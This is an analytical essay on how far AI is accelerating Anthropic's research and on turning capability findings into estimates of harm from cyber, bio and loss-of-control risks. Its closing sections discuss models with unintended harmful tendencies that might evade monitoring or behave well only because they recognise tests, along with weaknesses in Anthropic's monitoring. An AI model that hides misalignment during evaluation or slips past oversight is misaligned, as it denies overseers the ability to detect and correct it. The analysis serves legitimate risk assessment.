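By May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase. Faster coding has had only moderate effects on software releases elsewhere, but Anthropic's main product is the next Claude model. If Claude helps researchers build its successor sooner, each generation could arrive faster than the last, leaving people less time to correct any problems.

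### Anthropic's threshold and its August statement

Anthropic defined in advance what would count as a large speed-up. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to its models' abilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the July 2026 version as two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect its models to improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating the research rather than faster growth in compute or another input.

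Both conditions are open to interpretation. The first depends on the choice of baseline. Suppose a company's models gained an average of 15 points a year on some index before AI helped, and 18 points a year during the best sustained stretch. A current rate of 30 points a year is twice the average but only 1.7 times the best. The second condition, as Cotra describes it, sets no minimum share of the speed-up that must come from AI.

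In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, because models had saturated its best task-based tests.

METR also read a private version of the Risk Report, in which Anthropic was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been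 more informative than "less than 2".

The public statement was accurate if the true figure was 1.97, but nobody can measure the pace of research to within 1.5%. An official who read the statement in August could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic was some way from its threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the threshold. By early November, Anthropic had written in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

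### What METR measured

METR published that review on 5 November together with a larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR carried out the study. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

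The main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. For models that Anthropic never released, METR used the date when most employees gained access. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since then as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

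The interval is too narrow to cover all the uncertainty, because it allows only for errors in each model's score. When METR analysed the data in other ways, including with different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Even the narrower interval leaves it unclear whether Anthropic has passed 2. Treating that interval as a rough probability distribution gives a 35% to 55% chance that it has, depending on the distribution's shape.

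When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR gives two possible explanations. The AECI may understate Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the recent change look too large. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the lower figure could be misleading.

Evidence from unreleased models strengthens the case for a lasting speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an analyst looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) But the models released internally to staff since then lie on a steeper line, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

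A jump and a steeper slope could also have happened together. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) used Claude to redraw METR's chart with a jump at Mythos Preview. The slope after the jump was 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the change began ten weeks later. Both versions fit quite well by eye. dprkay guesses that the speed-up was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently.

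Most of the METR team concluded, from these scores and evidence it could not publish, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports some of METR's reasons for caution. The speed-up may apply only to "well-specified tasks" that a program or a language model can grade. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, or had an unusually slow period before late 2025. METR's estimate could also be too low, for example if AI is closer to automating the research than it appears. The newest models are harder to score because Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

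### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part when progress sped up in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the increase.

Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. dprkay found that two of the 11 researchers quoted in the report mentioned hiring, and that one researcher's preferred explanation appears only as "redacted non-AI factor".

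If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in the pace of progress, it has less than doubled that pace. Suppose the old pace was 1 and the current pace is 2. AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI would therefore be making progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 / 1.2). Lifland and colleagues of the AI Futures Project give the same figure. This difference may partly explain the confusion over Anthropic's August statement. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company was comparing the pace of its research with what it would be without AI, while the threshold is relative to the past pace.

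The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation for the change in slope. A comment on the METR report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that the best ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. That change came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, at a different time, so the industry's rate of progress did not double twice. Anthropic may have gained later from the same technique, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. In 2024 nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, which were then too weak to help much.

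METR's time horizons give this some support. Their doubling time for recent models was 89 days in the January revision and about 110 days in the November update, so public models show no second speed-up. The comparison is weak, though, because the tasks changed between the two estimates.

OpenAI provides a better test. Its researchers also use powerful coding agents, so if AI assistance is the main cause of Anthropic's faster progress, OpenAI's scores should start to rise faster again. If they don't, the delayed arrival of reasoning training becomes a more likely explanation for Anthropic's progress. METR and nostalgebraist could both be right about late 2025, but they disagree about what has kept the pace high since then. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence on that point.

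### What readers cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

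METR published the chart, so readers can debate the slope of 1.9, but they cannot check the reasoning behind the 80% estimate or METR's finding that no bottleneck was holding back further acceleration. They also have no separate figures for stages of training such as pretraining and reinforcement learning. Bot Mutiny adds that, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

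Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The explanation is plausible, since a detailed account of how a leading company doubled its pace would be valuable to competitors. METR did not endorse the explanation, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

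METR has some conflicts of interest. During the period, a member of the team discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. In its favour, METR did criticise Anthropic, writing that the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

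METR had also challenged the company in May, in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. It objected to a staff survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it.

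METR reached the same conclusion as Anthropic, but from different evidence. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of those fields. If METR had seen only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's case relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the survey and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

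Officials reading the November review can use the May one as a model. They can accept that Anthropic has sped up without accepting the estimate of 1.9, and accept that estimate without believing AI caused 80% of the increase. They can also accept all of METR's conclusions and still reject what others infer from them.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Cotra starts with METR's estimate that progress has doubled and derives from it how much AI must be helping each researcher.

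If training compute is growing no faster than before, better algorithms must account for all the extra growth in effective compute. Suppose compute used to grow 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency 10×, so effective compute grew 50×. Doubling that pace means growing 50× in six months, or 2,500× in a year. Compute still contributes 5×, so algorithms must contribute 500× instead of 10×. Since 500 is about 10 to the power of 2.7, algorithms must improve about 2.7 times as fast.

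Cotra puts this number at about 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. This part of the argument holds up well. If compute grows 5× a year, 2.5 corresponds to past efficiency gains of 25× a year and 3 to gains of 5× a year, both well within Ho's range of 2× to 50×. But this assumes that the AECI rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute.

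The next part concerns how researchers find better algorithms. They need both labour, to think of ideas and implement them, and computing power, to test them. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs:

rate of algorithmic gains ∝ labour^a × experiment compute^(1 − a)

The weight a sets how much labour matters. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so a is 0.5. If experiment compute stays on its earlier trend, the rate of algorithmic improvement rises with the square root of labour, so making algorithms improve two to three times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

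Nobody has measured *a* directly, and small changes in it have large effects. The table shows the labour uplift needed for several overall speed-ups, again assuming that compute previously grew 5× a year and efficiency 10×.

| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in algorithmic gains | Labour uplift if a = 0.7 | Labour uplift if a = 0.5 | Labour uplift if a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
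| 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 4.8 | 14 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 7.3 | 27 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 8.3 | 19 | 139 |

Even if Cotra is right about the weight, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 becomes 2.3 to 19. With dprkay's slope of 1.63, the uplift would be 4.3. The derivation therefore gives reasonable support to the claim that researchers are speeding up more than the models are, but not to any particular figure.

The formula also assumes that extra labour can always make up for a shortage of experiments. But if an experiment takes two weeks to run, faster thinking will not shorten it. If labour is a poor substitute for experiments, AI help alone might be unable to double progress, however large the uplift, and something else would have to explain much of the speed-up METR found. An analyst who believes strongly in compute bottlenecks should be more sceptical of METR's 80% estimate. One alternative explanation is that Anthropic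 moved compute towards experiments, which the check it dropped might have helped to reveal.

Cotra then raises the uplift from 4–9 to "maybe" 10, because easy ideas run out. Before AI helped, Anthropic could offset this by hiring people and adding compute. Progress at twice the old pace uses up ideas twice as fast, while the workforce grows at roughly its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to hold the pace steady.

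The size of this adjustment is very uncertain. Suppose that staff used to grow 1.5× a year and experiment compute 5×, and that this was just enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If staff and compute are weighted equally, keeping algorithmic gains at twice their old rate for six months would require the uplift to rise from 4 to about 11. Keeping them at three times the old rate would require it to rise from 9 to about 67. Cotra's figure of 10 is near the bottom of that range. An analyst who finds 67 implausible has reason to doubt an earlier assumption, such as how fast ideas run out or how much of the speed-up is due to AI.

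As support, Cotra cites informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their uplift at about 12-fold. Those reports came from emoji votes in Slack polls, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. Staff were also reporting how much faster they did their own work, whereas Cotra's 10-fold uplift means that each researcher gets ten days to work, think and talk to colleagues for every day that passes in the outside world. In a METR survey published in May (2026), the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The similarity between the 10-fold and 12-fold figures should therefore carry little weight.

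In April, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research assessed a similar claim in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, using the same demanding definition. Under that definition, a fourfold uplift means Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and giving them up for staff who could do four hours' work in every hour. Redwood considered an uplift that large very unlikely at the time. Models have improved since, but a tenfold uplift in October would require a large change within about six months. It would also be hard to reconcile with Naam's evidence that agents still often fail at short tasks without help.

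### A second estimate, from merged code

Thomas Kwa, who led METR's original work on time horizons, estimated the uplift without using benchmark scores. Kwa (2026) began with Anthropic's report that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Research involves more than coding, so research output need not have grown eightfold. But under every economic model Kwa considered, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output.

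In a simple Cobb-Douglas model, an eightfold rise in code doubles a researcher's output if coding once accounted for a third of their useful effort (8^(1/3) = 2). If coding accounted for half, output rises 2.8-fold.

The estimate depends heavily on Kwa's assumption that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If agents write twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase is fourfold, so output rises only 1.6-fold or 2-fold in the same two cases. People may also ask agents for code they would not have thought worth writing themselves. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and conclusion, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

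Kwa's result is a lower limit and covers only coding, so it is compatible with Cotra's higher figure, but also with much slower progress. In Cotra's model, before any allowance for ideas running out, a twofold labour uplift speeds up algorithmic gains by a factor of about 1.4 (the square root of 2) and overall progress by a factor of only about 1.24. Doubling the pace of overall progress requires a labour uplift of more than sevenfold. Someone who trusts the code figures but doubts METR's redacted evidence could therefore accept that AI greatly helps researchers and still believe that Anthropic is well short of its threshold.

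### Extrapolating to superintelligence

Cotra's last inference is that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, could arrive within a year on a naive extrapolation. The inference depends on the acceleration compounding, with better AI helping researchers build still better AI sooner.

How soon this happens depends on how much progress it takes to double the pace again. Suppose the pace is now twice the old one and rises smoothly as the models improve. If doubling it again takes one year's worth of progress at the old rate, the pace will reach ten times the old one in about 7 months. If doubling takes two years' worth, reaching that pace will take about 14 months, and if it takes four years' worth, about 28 months. A prediction of superintelligence within a year therefore requires strong feedback, and the current pace is not enough to determine how strong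 the feedback is.

Over the past year, Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress and its pace doubled, but this is only one rough observation. METR thinks other factors probably caused much of the initial increase, so the feedback from AI alone may be weaker than this suggests. METR's main analysis describes a faster but constant pace since October 2025, whereas the scores should be curving upwards if the acceleration is already compounding. dprkay's guess that the pace rose from 1.5 to 2 during 2026 would fit such a curve, but the scores are too noisy to confirm it.

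METR did not observe any bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, though researchers described "signs of life". dprkay suggests some limits that could take effect later, including a shortage of experts to hire and the large share of training compute that reinforcement learning already uses. Cost could also become a limit. Among OpenAI's researchers, AI use at the 90th percentile doubled between 10 July and 15 August, to $7,500 a day. If it kept doubling at that rate, it would exceed $8 million a day per researcher at that percentile within a year. Falling prices would help, but AI use clearly cannot keep growing that fast.

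The AI Futures Project based a forecast on METR's estimate. In August, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's expected dates had become only slightly earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest in the group, gave a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029, meaning AI so good that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. After METR's report, all the group's forecasters expected this milestone during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The group calculates that an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 puts Anthropic five months ahead of its AI 2027 scenario.

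Their preferred method in August shows why an uplift estimate can change a forecast date so much. They took the uplift AI gives software engineers, subtracted 1, and estimated how quickly the remainder doubles. Suppose it doubles every six months, and full automation of coding requires an uplift of 9. Reaching 9 would take 18 months from an uplift of 2, but only about eight and a half months from an uplift of 4. The gap between Kwa's minimum and Cotra's estimate could therefore move a forecast by a year or more.

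Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast in response to METR's assessment, so an official who cites both as independent support would count much of the same evidence twice.

### Where the readings diverge

Mowshowitz draws similar conclusions about timing but was not surprised by the report. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had given a speed-up of at least 1.5, and company insiders had been warning about fast progress for some time. Mowshowitz had already taken those warnings seriously, so the report changed Mowshowitz's views only slightly. Others had expected much less, including one researcher who had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year and so had more reason to change their mind.

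| Readings | Step at which they part | What divides them | What could help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in August and METR | Measurement | Whether to describe 1.97 as less than 2 or as roughly 2 | A published range for the estimate |
| METR and dprkay | Measurement | Whether progress has a new slope, or a jump and a smaller change in slope | Scores for more internal models of the same size |
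| METR and nostalgebraist | Measurement | Whether AI help or late reasoning training explains the faster pace | Whether OpenAI's scores speed up a second time |
| Cotra and Kwa | Measurement | How far above 2 the researcher uplift is | Records of completed research, in place of lines of code |
| METR and Cotra | Projection | METR gives no public forecast, while Cotra asks what follows if the acceleration compounds | Whether the pace rises well above 2 in 2027 |
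| Cotra and Lifland and colleagues | Projection | Cotra presents a naive extrapolation, while the AI Futures Project adopts a date as its forecast | Tests of AI on open-ended research |
| Lifland and colleagues and Mowshowitz | Projection | How much they already believed before the report | Forecasts recorded before the next assessment |
| Anthropic and Mowshowitz | Decision | Who should see the redacted evidence | Confidential review by people who do not work for a competitor |

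METR's and Mowshowitz's judgements about danger could also both be correct, because they concern different systems. METR judged that the models of July posed a low risk of catastrophe, while Mowshowitz thinks that full recursive self-improvement on this schedule would probably kill everyone. An official who quotes METR's "low" in reply to Mowshowitz has not addressed his concern, which is about models that do not exist yet.

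Anthropic and Mowshowitz agree that AI is speeding up the research and that competitors could misuse the details. Mowshowitz credits the company for allowing the investigation and accepts that a public report required redactions. But he backs a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A legislator could support a subpoena without believing Cotra's extrapolation, since the redacted evidence on bottlenecks would be useful even if it showed that the acceleration was about to stop.

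## Turning a capability finding into an estimate of harm

Neither faster research at Anthropic nor a model that can write an attack on a web browser causes harm by itself. Someone must want to cause harm and have access to the model, or an AI must cause it unprompted. The remaining steps of the attack must also work, and the defences must fail. An analyst who reports a capability as if it were a risk assumes that these conditions hold without checking them.

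### The chain from capability to harm

For AI-assisted attacks, these conditions form a chain in which each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded (the vertical bar means "given"):

expected harm per year = attempts × P(access to the model) × P(attack works | access) × P(defences fail | attack works) × damage

The risk AI adds is all the harm people cause with AI available minus the harm they would cause without it.

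A large gain at one step of an attack can lead to a much smaller gain overall. In an invented example, 100 groups try each year to shut off a city's water by hacking. Without AI, 5 of them can write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Those 5 are skilled, so 40% of them, or 2 groups, reach the controls of the pumps. A new model lets 50 groups write an exploit, but the 45 newcomers know little about industrial equipment, and only 2% of them reach the controls. The number of groups that can write an exploit rises tenfold, while the average number that reach the controls rises from 2 to 2.9 a year.

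| Invented example | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that try in a year | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of writing an exploit | 5% | 50% |
| Chance of reaching the pumps, given an exploit | 40% | 5.8% |
| Chance that operators cannot restore the supply by hand, given that | 10% | 10% |
| Expected shutdowns per year | 0.20 | 0.29 |

The total rises by 45%, from 0.2 to 0.29 shutdowns a year. Multiplying the old total by ten would give two shutdowns a year, which is too high because the 40% applied only to the skilled groups. If safeguards kept four-fifths of the newcomers from using the model, the total would rise only to 0.22. A step that already succeeds 25% of the time can improve at most fourfold, because its success rate cannot exceed 100%.

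A later model could remove the limiting link. If the next model taught newcomers to reach the pumps as often as skilled groups do, expected shutdowns would rise from 0.29 to 2 a year. Without the help on exploits, the same lessons would have added nothing, because the only groups to get that far already had the skill. Analysts therefore need to know which link limits the total and test new models on it.

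### What hacking puzzles told five experts

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides a cybercrime scenario into six factors and gives experts' estimates for one of them. In the scenario, a criminal group sends deceptive emails tailored to employees of a large American company, installs malware, takes control of more of the network, and steals data or money or demands a ransom. The six factors are the number of such groups, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of getting into the network, the chance of developing and deploying working malware, the chance of achieving the group's aims, and the damage. The study covered only the malware factor, and it assumed that the group already had full use of the AI model.

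The researchers took five puzzles from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. Each puzzle has a first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team needed, and the five ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts assumed it was the hardest one a model could solve and estimated the group's chance of producing the malware. The researchers told them that the chance without AI was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters. The experts had 15 minutes per puzzle to make an estimate, discuss it in one of two panels and revise it.

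The estimated chance of success rose to 30–35% with the models of early 2025, and to 40–65% with a model able to solve the hardest puzzles. If the other links stayed the same, the rise to 40–65% would multiply expected damage by 1.6 to 2.6.

The researchers invited 20 experts, but after withdrawals and two misreadings of the question, they had five usable answers on the hardest puzzle. Three experts in one group answered 70%, 70% and 75%, while two in the other both answered 38%. The mean is 58%, but no expert gave an answer close to that. On the easiest puzzle, all five answered between 25.5% and 28%, partly because they had just read a figure of 25%.

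Both groups had the same information about the puzzles. The first reasoned that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard problems would help them greatly. The second thought the puzzles were too isolated, since real malware involves many connected problems, and also argued that few people know how to use a model well. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more puzzles won't narrow this gap. They recommend measuring the link between capability and harm more directly, for example with trials that compare people working with and without AI.

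The five experts worked in two groups, so their estimates also provide less evidence than five independent ones would. One member of the second group wrote that the discussion had shifted their attention from how hard a puzzle was to how realistic it was. Because the puzzles came in order of difficulty, some participants felt drawn to raise their estimate with each one. These problems make the study weak evidence for any particular percentage, though it is still good evidence of why experts disagree.

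Developers usually publish a percentage score, so using this mapping for a real model requires another conversion. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a simple method, which assumes that a model scoring 48% on Cybench can solve the easiest 48% of its puzzles, those with first solve times below 21 minutes. This assumption is crude, and errors matter at that level because the five experts' average estimate rose from 27% for the 7-minute puzzle to 36% for the next one, which took 42 minutes. The method stops working at the top of the scale because every model that solves nearly all the puzzles gets the same estimate.

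### How much Claude Mythos Preview changed

Models reached the top of that scale in spring 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it judged too dangerous for general release. It gave selected organisations access to the model and up to $100 million in credits so that they could secure their software. The company said the model was a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines the public evidence for each claim separately.

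The evidence on exploiting flaws is strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a single index, using a version of its ECI method. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Several people who had reported that the two models were equally good had seen results for an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and others had relied on benchmarks, including Cybench, that both models nearly saturated.

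The practical gain in finding flaws is unclear. At 21 organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But the organisations were also spending far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The startup AISLE says some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, had reportedly already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview then found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

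Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in finding flaws is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. The curl result doesn't fit this view well, although curl's maintainers didn't consider the number of false alarms high. If Epoch is right, the gain could still matter, because checking reports takes time from human experts, who are scarce.

A seven-month lead measures how early an ability arrived. It does not estimate attacks or damage, but it roughly indicates how much time restricted access could provide. If the earlier trend continued, other models would reach the same level around November 2026, or between July 2026 and May 2027 on the wider interval. In November, an open-weight model was building working attacks on Firefox from recent patches, although that test did not compare it with Mythos Preview.

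Tests that cover several links at once avoid some of the guesswork. The UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks require a model to find and carry out a whole sequence of attacks. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports significant improvement on them. In one simulation, called Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the full attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. However, Quinn, a journalist at the news site Digit, reports that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, so the last link, the failure of defences, remains unmeasured.

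Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 had similar scores on many tests and that its release caused no catastrophe. The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety. Even if the release had raised the chance of a catastrophe to 10% a year, there would still be about a 98% chance of two months passing without one.

The same ability also helps defenders find and repair flaws before anybody exploits them. Whether it raises or lowers total harm depends largely on how quickly defenders install the repairs. Epoch AI expects that, if these abilities became widely available, defenders would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

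### Asking for the end of the chain

For biological weapons, the Forecasting Research Institute asked directly about the outcome rather than about each separate link. In 2025 it recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 killing more than 100,000 people, and how various AI capabilities and safeguards would change that chance. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI models gained several hypothetical capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

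A constant annual risk of 0.3% adds up to about 3% over ten years, while a constant annual risk of 1.5% adds up to about 14%. Whether the difference justifies an expensive safeguard also depends on the downsides of acting and of waiting.

An official cannot take 1.5% as today's risk. Leading models now far outperform expert virologists on a test of this kind, but the 1.5% estimate assumed several capabilities together. The experts who gave that estimate also multiplied the factors in their heads, so a reader cannot tell whether they were worried about more people gaining laboratory skills, weak safeguards or something else.

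A follow-up study focused on one link, using a randomised trial by the company Active Site of whether access to language models improved people's laboratory skills. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after seeing the results. They also predicted that the likelihood of a large outbreak would double if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. As in the invented water example, people who gain one skill may still lack the intent, the materials or the other skills.

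The range of forecasts narrowed noticeably after forecasters saw the trial results and one another's forecasts. Murray's two groups had also shared data, but they still disagreed. A likely reason for the difference is that the trial measured laboratory skill directly, whereas each expert had to guess how well the hacking puzzles represented real work. But forecasters may also have moved towards the middle because they could see the other forecasts, so the narrower range is not necessarily more accurate.

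AI companies can provide evidence on actors and access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reprints a statement by Amodei that Anthropic has blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons, which suggests that some people are trying. The company's safeguards have also failed unnoticed. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, and raised its risk rating for known biological and chemical weapons. An estimate of harm that assumed the classifiers worked throughout that period would have understated access.

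### When the AI itself is the actor

Loss of control has a similar chain, but the actor is the AI. For harm to occur, a model must have harmful tendencies its developer did not intend (misalignment) and be able to act on them, monitoring must miss what it does, and people must be unable to undo the damage in time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) follows roughly this order in its August assessment. The company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably stop lesser kinds from causing a catastrophe. It rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

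The "very unlikely" judgement rests on four weaker arguments, drawn from experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of those models. Anthropic says each argument alone makes hidden misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. If each cut the odds to a third of their previous value, four independent arguments would cut them to 1/81 of their starting value, but four that shared a flaw might cut them only to a third. Anthropic acknowledges a possible flaw of this sort: its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and a model could behave well in several of these studies only because it recognised them as tests.

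METR published an outside assessment on 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

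The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they assessed its argument without testing the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

A low risk rating that depends on a model's limited capabilities stops being valid as capabilities grow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 5% chance of having harmful tendencies, a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe if it has them, and a 30% chance of getting past monitoring and repair if it tries. Multiplying these gives a 0.015% chance of catastrophe. If a later model has a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, the result is 0.75%, fifty times higher, even though its alignment and monitoring are no worse.

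METR estimates that Anthropic's models have recently improved about twice as fast as before, so the July judgement of "low" may not last long. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow. Anyone who quotes "low" should therefore name the models, give the date and the reason, and find out which new ability would make that reason no longer hold.

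### Whether to put numbers on harm at all

Many people distrust figures like 1.5% because the figures look more exact than the judgement behind them. Errors also compound when estimates are multiplied together. If each of six estimates could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the result could be wrong by a factor of about 5.5 when the errors are independent, and by a factor of 64 when they all point the same way.

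Verbal ratings are just as uncertain as numerical estimates, but the uncertainty is harder to see. When Anthropic moved from "very low" to "low", readers couldn't tell whether it believed the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold. A wide numerical range would have told them more. Comparisons also tend to be more reliable than absolute estimates. The two groups in the malware study disagreed about how much a model that could solve the hardest puzzle would help. Their estimates imply about 1.5 times the baseline chance in one group and 2.9 times in the other, but both groups agreed that such a model would help more than the models of early 2025.

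The lack of past cases is a more serious problem. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether the annual risk of a major human-caused epidemic is 0.3% or 1.5%. Each year without such an epidemic is only slight evidence for the lower figure, and it would take about 90 of these years for the evidence to favour it by three to one. Officials cannot wait that long, and forecasters cannot build a track record on this question alone.

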